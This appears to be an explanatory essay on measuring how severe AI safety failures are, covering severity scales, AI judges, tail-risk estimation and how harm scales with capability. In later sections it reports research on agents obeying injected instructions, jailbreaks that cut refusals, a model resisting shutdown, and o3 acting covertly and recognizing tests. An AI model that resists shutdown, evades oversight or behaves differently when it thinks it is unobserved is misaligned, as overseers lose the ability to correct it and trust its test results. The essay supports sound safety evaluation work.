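The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer that follows OpenAI's content policy gets 1 for safety, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question would score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while general advice would score 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0.36 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice.

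In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3, which had learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but also differed from o3 in other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One AI grader marked the answers safe or unsafe. Another then rated the harmfulness of the unsafe ones as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

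Evaluators can measure harm per failure separately from the failure rate by looking only at unsafe answers. In both comparisons, unsafe answers from the model with the new training were less harmful. The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks. On those prompts, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful (11.0 percent moderately and 3.7 percent highly), compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

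The two models did not fail on exactly the same prompts, so the mix of failures could have affected this result, much as automatic braking changes the mix of crashes. GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures looked less severe on average, whereas they would have looked more severe if it had only stopped making mild errors. Either its worst failures disappeared or the same failures became milder. Comparing only the prompts on which both models failed would help to show which happened.

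In the controlled experiment, one trade-off was that the model with the new training gave unsafe answers to openly malicious requests slightly more often, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. A pass-or-fail test would record only a decline in safety because it doesn't measure how severe each failure is.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The new training reduced clearly unsafe answers by 33 percent in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 Thinking gave 50 percent fewer of them than o3. Answers that were unsafe to any degree, including borderline ones, fell by about a quarter in the first comparison (from 13 to 10 percent) and by a third in the second (from 15 to 10 percent). Clearly unsafe answers fell faster than the rest, so the remaining failures were milder on average. However, severity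 fell by less than 33 and 50 percent, because those figures are based on all answers and also include the drop in failure rate.

### A field of pass-or-fail tests

Few AI evaluations separate failure rate from harm per failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the designers' own judgment or an AI model's labels, or give no reason.

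Even benchmarks that collect graded scores often convert them into a rate. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses an AI judge to score the harm in simulated counseling sessions from 1 to 5, then counts every session scored 2 or more as a failure. Anthropic built its Bloom tool to measure both the severity and frequency of bad behavior, but the rate it plots is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10.

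Yu and colleagues have three proposals for measuring risk:

1. Evaluators should call their results observed frequencies, not probabilities, and adjust them for how often people make each kind of request. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9 percent of its hate-speech requests. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05 and 0.14 percent of the total. Multiplying gives about one failure per 91,000 queries for self-harm and one per 15,000 for hate speech.
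2. They should base severity levels on an established scale. One of the suggested models is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which NHTSA uses in its crash ratings.
3. They should state how uncertain a result is and add a safety margin, as engineers do, for situations the test did not cover.

The researchers tried out their ideas on chatbots' replies to American teenagers with mental health problems. They based severity on a clinical scale of how urgently a young person needs help, and experts turned its four levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5 percent of replies. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59 percent of such conversations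 and Claude 3 percent. The difference in burden therefore mostly reflects exposure rather than how safe each model is.

### Too few failures to average

If agent A fails 20 of 1,000 tasks, an evaluator has 1,000 observations of whether it fails but only 20 of how severe its failures are. If none of the 20 is severe, the true share of severe failures could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues had even less data on τ-bench, where running 26 tasks five times each produced 130 conversations per model. A model that broke a rule in 5 percent of those conversations would provide only six or seven violations to study. As models improve and fail less often, the severity of their remaining failures becomes harder to measure.

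One solution is to make failures common on purpose, as a crash laboratory does. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model make small changes to ordinary programming tasks until another model completed the task but also did some damage. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can safely run more than once. An agent may avoid adding the text twice by emptying the first file, which the user didn't ask for. On the final 150 tasks, leading agents did what the user asked 95 percent of the time on average, but completed only 37 percent of tasks without the harm.

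These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm. That selection would help in studying severity, because it produces many failures, but the test records only whether the expected harm happened. Emptying one file therefore counts the same as weakening the security of a whole system.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more realistic approach, which takes real conversations with earlier models, has a new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehavior. Developers can then predict failure rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterward. The method still yields very few examples of the rarest behavior.

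In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, create variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. Suppose they keep a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages, and 30 percent of the final set produce responses above the severity threshold. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Direct testing would take more than 3,000 prompts, on average, to find one case.

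*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a deliberately unsafe copy of a language model. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each time the copy gives that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer.

Repeating either calculation for several thresholds would show how severe failures are as well as how common. But Eshra and colleagues have so far applied their method only to overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but seldom hurt anyone. Their probabilities also apply to artificially generated prompts, not to those people type.

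### Disputed severity scales

The choice of weights can determine which of two agents looks safer. Agents A and B have equal risk when medium violations are weighted 0.5 and low ones 0.25. With the mental health study's weights of 0.4 and 0.1, A's risk is 0.008, twice B's 0.004. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, and the right one may depend on the use. For example, a bank and a games company would probably disagree about how many misformatted replies are as bad as one leaked address.

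*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes its severity ratings as "author-assigned" and not empirically validated.

Severity grades have a firmer basis when they rest on observable facts about an action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents that have read malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. Its seven-level scale depends on whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it affected anyone besides the user, and whether it gave someone new access. Saving an attacker's note in a private file ranks low, and giving an outsider permanent access to a document ranks high. In one test, a defense reduced the number of successful attacks, but the most serious outcomes, which were rare, became slightly more common. The counts are too small to show that the defense made those outcomes more likely, but the success rate alone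 would not have shown the increase.

This scale ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Sending data to an outsider is level 4 and a reversible change to the user's own files is level 2, but that doesn't make the first twice as bad, so the average level has no clear meaning. The Abbreviated Injury Scale has the same limitation, and NHTSA avoids it by calculating the chance of an injury at level 3 or above. AI evaluators could similarly report the share of failures that are irreversible, without assigning a weight to each level.

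### Unreliable judges

Because people can't read thousands of long transcripts, most of these evaluations use an AI model as the judge, but judging severity is harder than detecting a failure. For *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored the harmfulness of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them, and their scores agreed well. The AI judge ranked the responses in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.63), but its scores were on average 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap was smallest for the most harmful responses, so the judge mostly overstated mild harm, which makes mild and severe failures look more alike.

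AI judges also disagree with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Their verdicts were more consistent on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all. Some judges changed their verdicts when the researchers translated or paraphrased a response without changing its meaning.

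Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Owiredu-Ashley's three AI judges agreed closely with one another and usually with a fixed set of rules, but all three missed cases in which an agent did one harmful thing and then something worse, rating only a single bad action.

A judge's errors can also change the measured balance between violation rate and severity. Suppose agent A has 20 real violations with a severity of 0.5, and the judge wrongly reports low-severity violations in another 20 tasks. The measured violation rate doubles to 4 percent, while mean severity falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A seems to fail more often but less severely, although its behavior hasn't changed. Gaps in police records similarly distort the measured number of injuries per crash.

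During testing, Chen and colleagues use a program instead of an AI judge to check, for instance, whether a file is empty. This works well for harms specified in advance but can't detect unexpected ones.

### Rare extreme harms

Now add agent C, which violates a rule on only 10 of 1,000 tasks but deletes a database each time. Its risk is also 0.01. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms such as bias, addresses this problem by comparing models on the average harm from their worst 5 percent of prompts. Applied to the three agents, the size of the group makes all the difference:

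| | Violations | Severity of each | Mean, all tasks | Mean, worst 5% | Mean, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 40 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Agent C | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 |

The worst 5 percent is 50 tasks, enough to include every violation by each agent, so the three still tie. They differ only on the worst 1 percent. As agents improve, the group has to be smaller to separate them, which leaves fewer cases to measure.

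A scale capped at 1 also understates extreme harm. Deleting one customer's records and deleting an airline's whole database might both get the top weight, and neither could count for more than four misformatted replies.

Financial losses have no such ceiling, but averaging them can still mislead. Yu and colleagues estimate what a medium-sized chatbot service might owe each year for reproducing copyrighted text. They multiply 3.6 million queries by the share intended to get around the model's safeguards (1 percent), the model's failure rate (0.6 percent), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2 percent) and typical damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, which they present as a rough illustration.

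The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical award and gives little weight to very large ones. The researchers put a very high award at $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is roughly $175,000 a year. Most of the expected harm would come from a few very large awards that a small sample would probably miss.

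Failures appear more severe in reports of real incidents than in benchmarks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyzes users' reports of damage by AI programming assistants and finds that these reports lean toward critical failures, such as lost data, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found mostly mild failures in benchmarks. People seldom report a misformatted reply, so incident reports probably overstate average severity. Benchmarks may understate it if they give agents little opportunity to do serious damage.

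Harm also depends on how much a failing agent can reach. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, adapts a formula that banks use to estimate loan losses. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would lose and the amount outstanding. The adapted formula multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the damage extends. Restricting the refund agent to one customer's account would shrink the blast radius even if the agent made as many errors as before.

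One concern is that many agents run on the same underlying model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of a destructive error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents fail each day. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The failure rate and the average harm per failing agent could be identical in the two cases, so testing one agent at a time wouldn't distinguish them.

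## Whether harm per failure is independent of AI capability

A crash test removes driving skill from the result by guaranteeing a crash. An evaluator could try something similar with an AI system by starting the test after the system has made a mistake, or by directly asking it for help with something harmful. If the comparison holds, the result would show how bad a failure is independently of the system's *capability*. This is its general ability to complete tasks, which researchers usually estimate from many benchmarks.

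Set out like the argument for frontal crash tests, the claim has four steps:

1. The tester imposes the mistake or the harmful request.
2. The system's capability can't change what the tester has imposed.
3. Capability therefore can't raise or lower the score.
4. The score therefore measures the harm that follows, and nothing else.

Steps 1 and 2 seem sound. Step 3 follows for cars but not for AI. During a crash, which lasts about a tenth of a second, the engine and steering play almost no role, and other parts of the car protect the occupants. An AI model has no such separate parts. The same model that makes a mistake also has to detect it, and the model that accepts a harmful request also has to carry it out.

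### Safety scores that follow capability

Capability affects many ordinary safety tests too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much, using chat models that are now far out of date:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
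2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each model's value on it became its capability score. This one number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark results.
3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent if the order is the same, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

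For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
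|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge likes its side of a conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
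| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. This is unsurprising for a test like TruthfulQA, since a model needs to know the facts to avoid a misconception about them. Ren and colleagues worried that a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on such benchmarks as progress on safety.

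A better formula can sometimes take capability out of a score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers that a model gives with confidence c and gets right with frequency p, it comes to

Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

Suppose one model assigns 90 percent confidence to its answers and is right 90 percent of the time, while another assigns 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term of the Brier score is zero for each, but their total scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The second term mostly reflects the model's accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone. Dividing deaths per mile by crashes per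 mile removes driving skill from a car's record in much the same way.

Later studies support some of these findings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior matched rankings on capability tests more closely than they matched rankings on other tests of the same concept. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

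Tests of refusal were an exception because they measured something distinct from capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues also found that agreement between benchmarks depended more on the scoring method than on the subject. Two benchmarks that used an AI judge tended to agree even when they were meant to measure different things. Some of the correlation with capability may therefore come from the format of the tests.

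The results for agents are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) estimated the capability of about 20 models from two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, although these changes could be due to chance. Models with similar capability but different developers often differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

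Among recent models, a gain in capability can leave safety almost unchanged. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

### Safety gained through capability

Safety improvements still count when they come from greater capability. If a better model recommends fewer wrong drug doses, patients benefit whether or not the developer calls the improvement "safety". Automatic braking also saves lives because it performs its task well.

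Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties, such as truthfulness, but reply that overall risk may not fall, because more capable models also have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Suppose an upgrade cuts a model's accidental harm from 10 units to 5 but raises the harm from misuse from 2 units to 8. Total harm rises from 12 to 13, although a benchmark that covers only accidents would show a 50 percent improvement.

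They also argue that researchers should focus on problems that will persist as developers build larger models. This is good advice for allocating research, but it doesn't make the other improvements less real. The objection is therefore right about accidents but doesn't apply to misuse.

### When the mistake has already happened

Suppose every test of the airline's refund agent begins just after it has sent a refund to the wrong customer. The expected harm is

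harm given the mistake = (1 − r) × cost if uncorrected + r × cost if corrected

where r is the chance that the agent notices the mistake and reverses it. If an uncorrected mistake costs $500 and a corrected one costs $20, an agent with r = 0.2 causes an average loss of $404. One with r = 0.8 causes an average loss of $116. The imposed mistake is identical, so the whole difference comes from what each agent can do afterward.

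Real agents differ in how well they recover from errors. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) read records of tool use by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often invented details such as file names, and was worse at recovering when a tool returned an error. The study was about misuse, but recovering from an error takes the same skill when the task is harmless.

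More capability doesn't always mean less harm, though. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) examines agents that inherit outdated information from another agent. Among small versions of the Qwen3 model, more capable ones relied less on this information, but it did significant net harm only to the second-smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest was probably already doing too badly to lose much, and the two larger ones still benefited on balance. If the pattern extends to other mistakes, upgrading from a very weak model to a mediocre one could make an imposed failure more harmful.

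An evaluator could remove the effect of capability completely by stopping the agent right after the mistake and counting the damage. The loss would then depend very little on the model and mostly on how large a refund the airline allows and whether its bank can recall the payment. This test is the closest match to a crash test, and it measures the permissions, backups and alarms around the model. Choi's proposal for "crashworthy" software would have courts examine similar protections.

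### When someone asks for harm

*Harm given an attempt* is the expected harm when someone has already tried to use an AI system to cause it. It is roughly the product of two factors:

harm given an attempt = chance that the system complies × harm when it complies

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed their benchmark, AgentHarm, to measure both whether an agent refuses malicious tasks and how well it can carry them out. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, in categories such as fraud and harassment. The agent uses simulated tools, so its actions affect no one. Its harm score depends on how many of the required steps it completes, and a separate judge records whether it refused. Each task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which measures how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

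*AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted by Princeton University, shows these measures side by side for six models from 2024:

| | Refused | Harm score, all tasks | Harm score when not refusing | Score on harmless twins when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 12% | 92% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| o1 | 76% | 14% | 55% | 81% |
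| o1-mini | 72% | 15% | 50% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 7% | 38% | 31% |

Llama has the lowest overall harm score, and Claude is close behind. Claude refused nearly everything but was very effective when it complied. Llama refused slightly less often, but it completed little of what it attempted, even on harmless tasks. If an attacker got each model to comply half the time, Claude's harm score would be about 46 percent and Llama's about 19 percent.

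For these six models, the Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.71, so the better a model was at harmless work, the more harm it tended to do when it complied. But six models are very few. Wang and colleagues saw a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks in their first seven models, but it was close to zero once they had 18.

The tasks behind the conditional harm scores also differ from model to model. The leaderboard's percentages are consistent with 176 tasks, which would leave only 21 that Claude did not refuse, probably the ones that looked least harmful. Cars with automatic braking present a similar problem, because the crashes they still have are not typical of crashes in general. Having so few tasks also makes the score less certain. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), one model produced harmful output in all 23 cases where it let a harmful request through,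 but the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 86 percent.

A jailbreak is the closest equivalent to an imposed crash, because it reduces the selection problem by making models comply with most of the tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues applied a general-purpose jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85 to 17 percent. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 82 percent, the same as on the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84 percent, compared with 90 percent on the harmless versions. With most refusals removed, the harm score was close to a measure of capability.

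This is partly by design, because the benchmark counts completed steps, not victims or dollars. Still, a fraud that fails halfway usually does less damage than one that succeeds. In their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 on safety because it can help with harms, such as designing weapons, that are far beyond GPT-2's abilities.

Capability therefore has opposite effects on accidents and misuse. A heavy car protects its own driver but endangers people in other cars. Similarly, a capable agent protects its user from mistakes but can do more harm to other people if the user is malicious. The harm per attempted misuse is closer to a vehicle's aggressivity, the danger it poses to people in other vehicles, than to its crashworthiness.

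### Refusing and failing

An overall harm score can't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm's main score counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the model Command-R seldom took unsafe actions, partly because it seldom used its tools. It used them for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

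If AI agents are safe because they are incompetent, that safety will disappear as they improve. In May 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found signs of this. One study tested web agents with malicious instructions hidden in the pages they read. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. The researchers called this "security by incompetence".

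In several of the reviewed benchmarks, risk appeared to rise with capability. In one, larger models were often easier for a compromised fellow agent to manipulate. In another, more capable agents misbehaved more on average, for example by avoiding oversight. Li and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and did not verify it themselves.

They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.20 had the worst result on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on AgentHarm, but attacks on them in AgentDojo succeeded every time.

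Li and colleagues explain that these three models are so capable that they follow every instruction, including the attacker's. If so, risk would rise with capability in this case. But the same three models resisted every attack in InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions, so the explanation seems incomplete at best.

Some evidence, however, suggests that harm per failure depends little on capability. *FUSE* tested 12 models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological risks. Newer models knew more in every family, but the severity of their answers when they complied stayed within a range of 8.6 points out of 100. Knowledge, resistance to pressure and severity were only weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.33 to 0.56. The AI judge may have missed some differences, since its ranking of answers by harm only roughly matched the human experts' ranking. *A Multi-Turn Framework for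 Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) likewise found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more harmful help. Results did vary a lot between models, possibly because developers had trained some more carefully to be safe.

These results make it likely that harm given compliance rises with capability when an agent has to carry out a long task. The case is weaker when the model only gives information, perhaps because the person still has to do most of the work. One way to find out is to measure *uplift*, or how much more harm people could do with an AI system than without it. Experiments with people can take months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The forecast would work only if some kinds of capability predict harm.

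### Differences from a crash test

An attacker, unlike a concrete wall in a car crash, can change tactics after each refusal. In one of *FUSE*'s tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a dangerous request in the first round of a conversation and gave a full answer by the fifth. Persistence helps even without new tactics. If a system refuses 90 percent of requests and each try is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave jailbroken agents five tries at each task and kept the best, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 71 to 84 percent and Mistral Large 2's from 67 to 91 percent.

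A harmful request also lacks the clear starting point of an impact. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that an agent may accept a task and refuse only partway through, after it may have done some damage. Refusals also did not match the severity of the harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2 percent of harassment tasks at the first step but only 1.4 percent of online fraud tasks, although fraud can do great damage. Multiplying an average refusal rate by an average severity would therefore give the wrong total, as the same method does for a car whose most frequent crashes are also its deadliest.

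The severity of an AI failure has no obvious upper limit. A car crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles, but a cyberattack can spread to computers all over the world. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the financial harm from AI-assisted attacks at the capability level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It compares this harm with a legal benchmark of $1 billion and tests baselines for annual harm from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capability rather than the number of attackers. Harm per attempt would not reflect a resulting increase in attacks, just as deaths per crash would not reflect an increase in crashes.

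An AI system may also behave differently during a test. Car manufacturers have strengthened only the side that a test hits, but the tested car has the same structure on the road. According to *Norms at a Price* (2026), AI models can often tell a test from real use. Given one transcript of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

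*Norms at a Price* also discusses an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the share of cases in which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. The researchers who ran the experiment found evidence that this awareness reduces covert behavior. The training probably helped, but o3 may act covertly more than 0.4 percent of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it.

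### What evaluators can borrow

Imposed failures are useful even though they don't remove the effect of capability. If every agent starts with the same mistaken refund, differences in how often agents make mistakes, or what kinds they make, can't distort the comparison. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait for rare errors. The result measures damage and recovery together, which may be what the airline wants to know.

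Limited permissions limit how severe a failure can be. If an agent can refund at most $200 per customer, a single mistaken refund can't cost more than $200, however capable the agent is. But a test result applies only to systems with similar permissions. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 26 gave agents only a fixed, restricted set of tools, so a good score on those benchmarks may mean only that the agent had little power to do harm.

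Such limits also work only if the system doesn't get around them. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a model resisted attempts to shut it down in 97 percent of trials. Unlike a crash barrier, which doesn't get weaker as drivers become more skilled, a software restriction may fail against a more capable model.

Reversible actions help in a similar way. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. An airline could hold each refund for a day before paying it and keep deleted bookings for a month. These delays would reduce the harm from a mistake if a person or another program noticed it, even if the agent never did.

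Evaluators should also report refusals, harm when the model doesn't refuse, and performance on harmless tasks separately, as AgentHarm allows. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at harmless tasks, much as NHTSA compares frontal crash ratings only between vehicles of similar weight. When they didn't refuse, GPT-4o and o1 scored 83 and 81 percent on the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks. On the harmful tasks they didn't refuse, GPT-4o scored 83 percent and o1 only 55. That gap may partly reflect which tasks each model refused, but it suggests that equally capable models can differ in how much harm they do once they start to comply.
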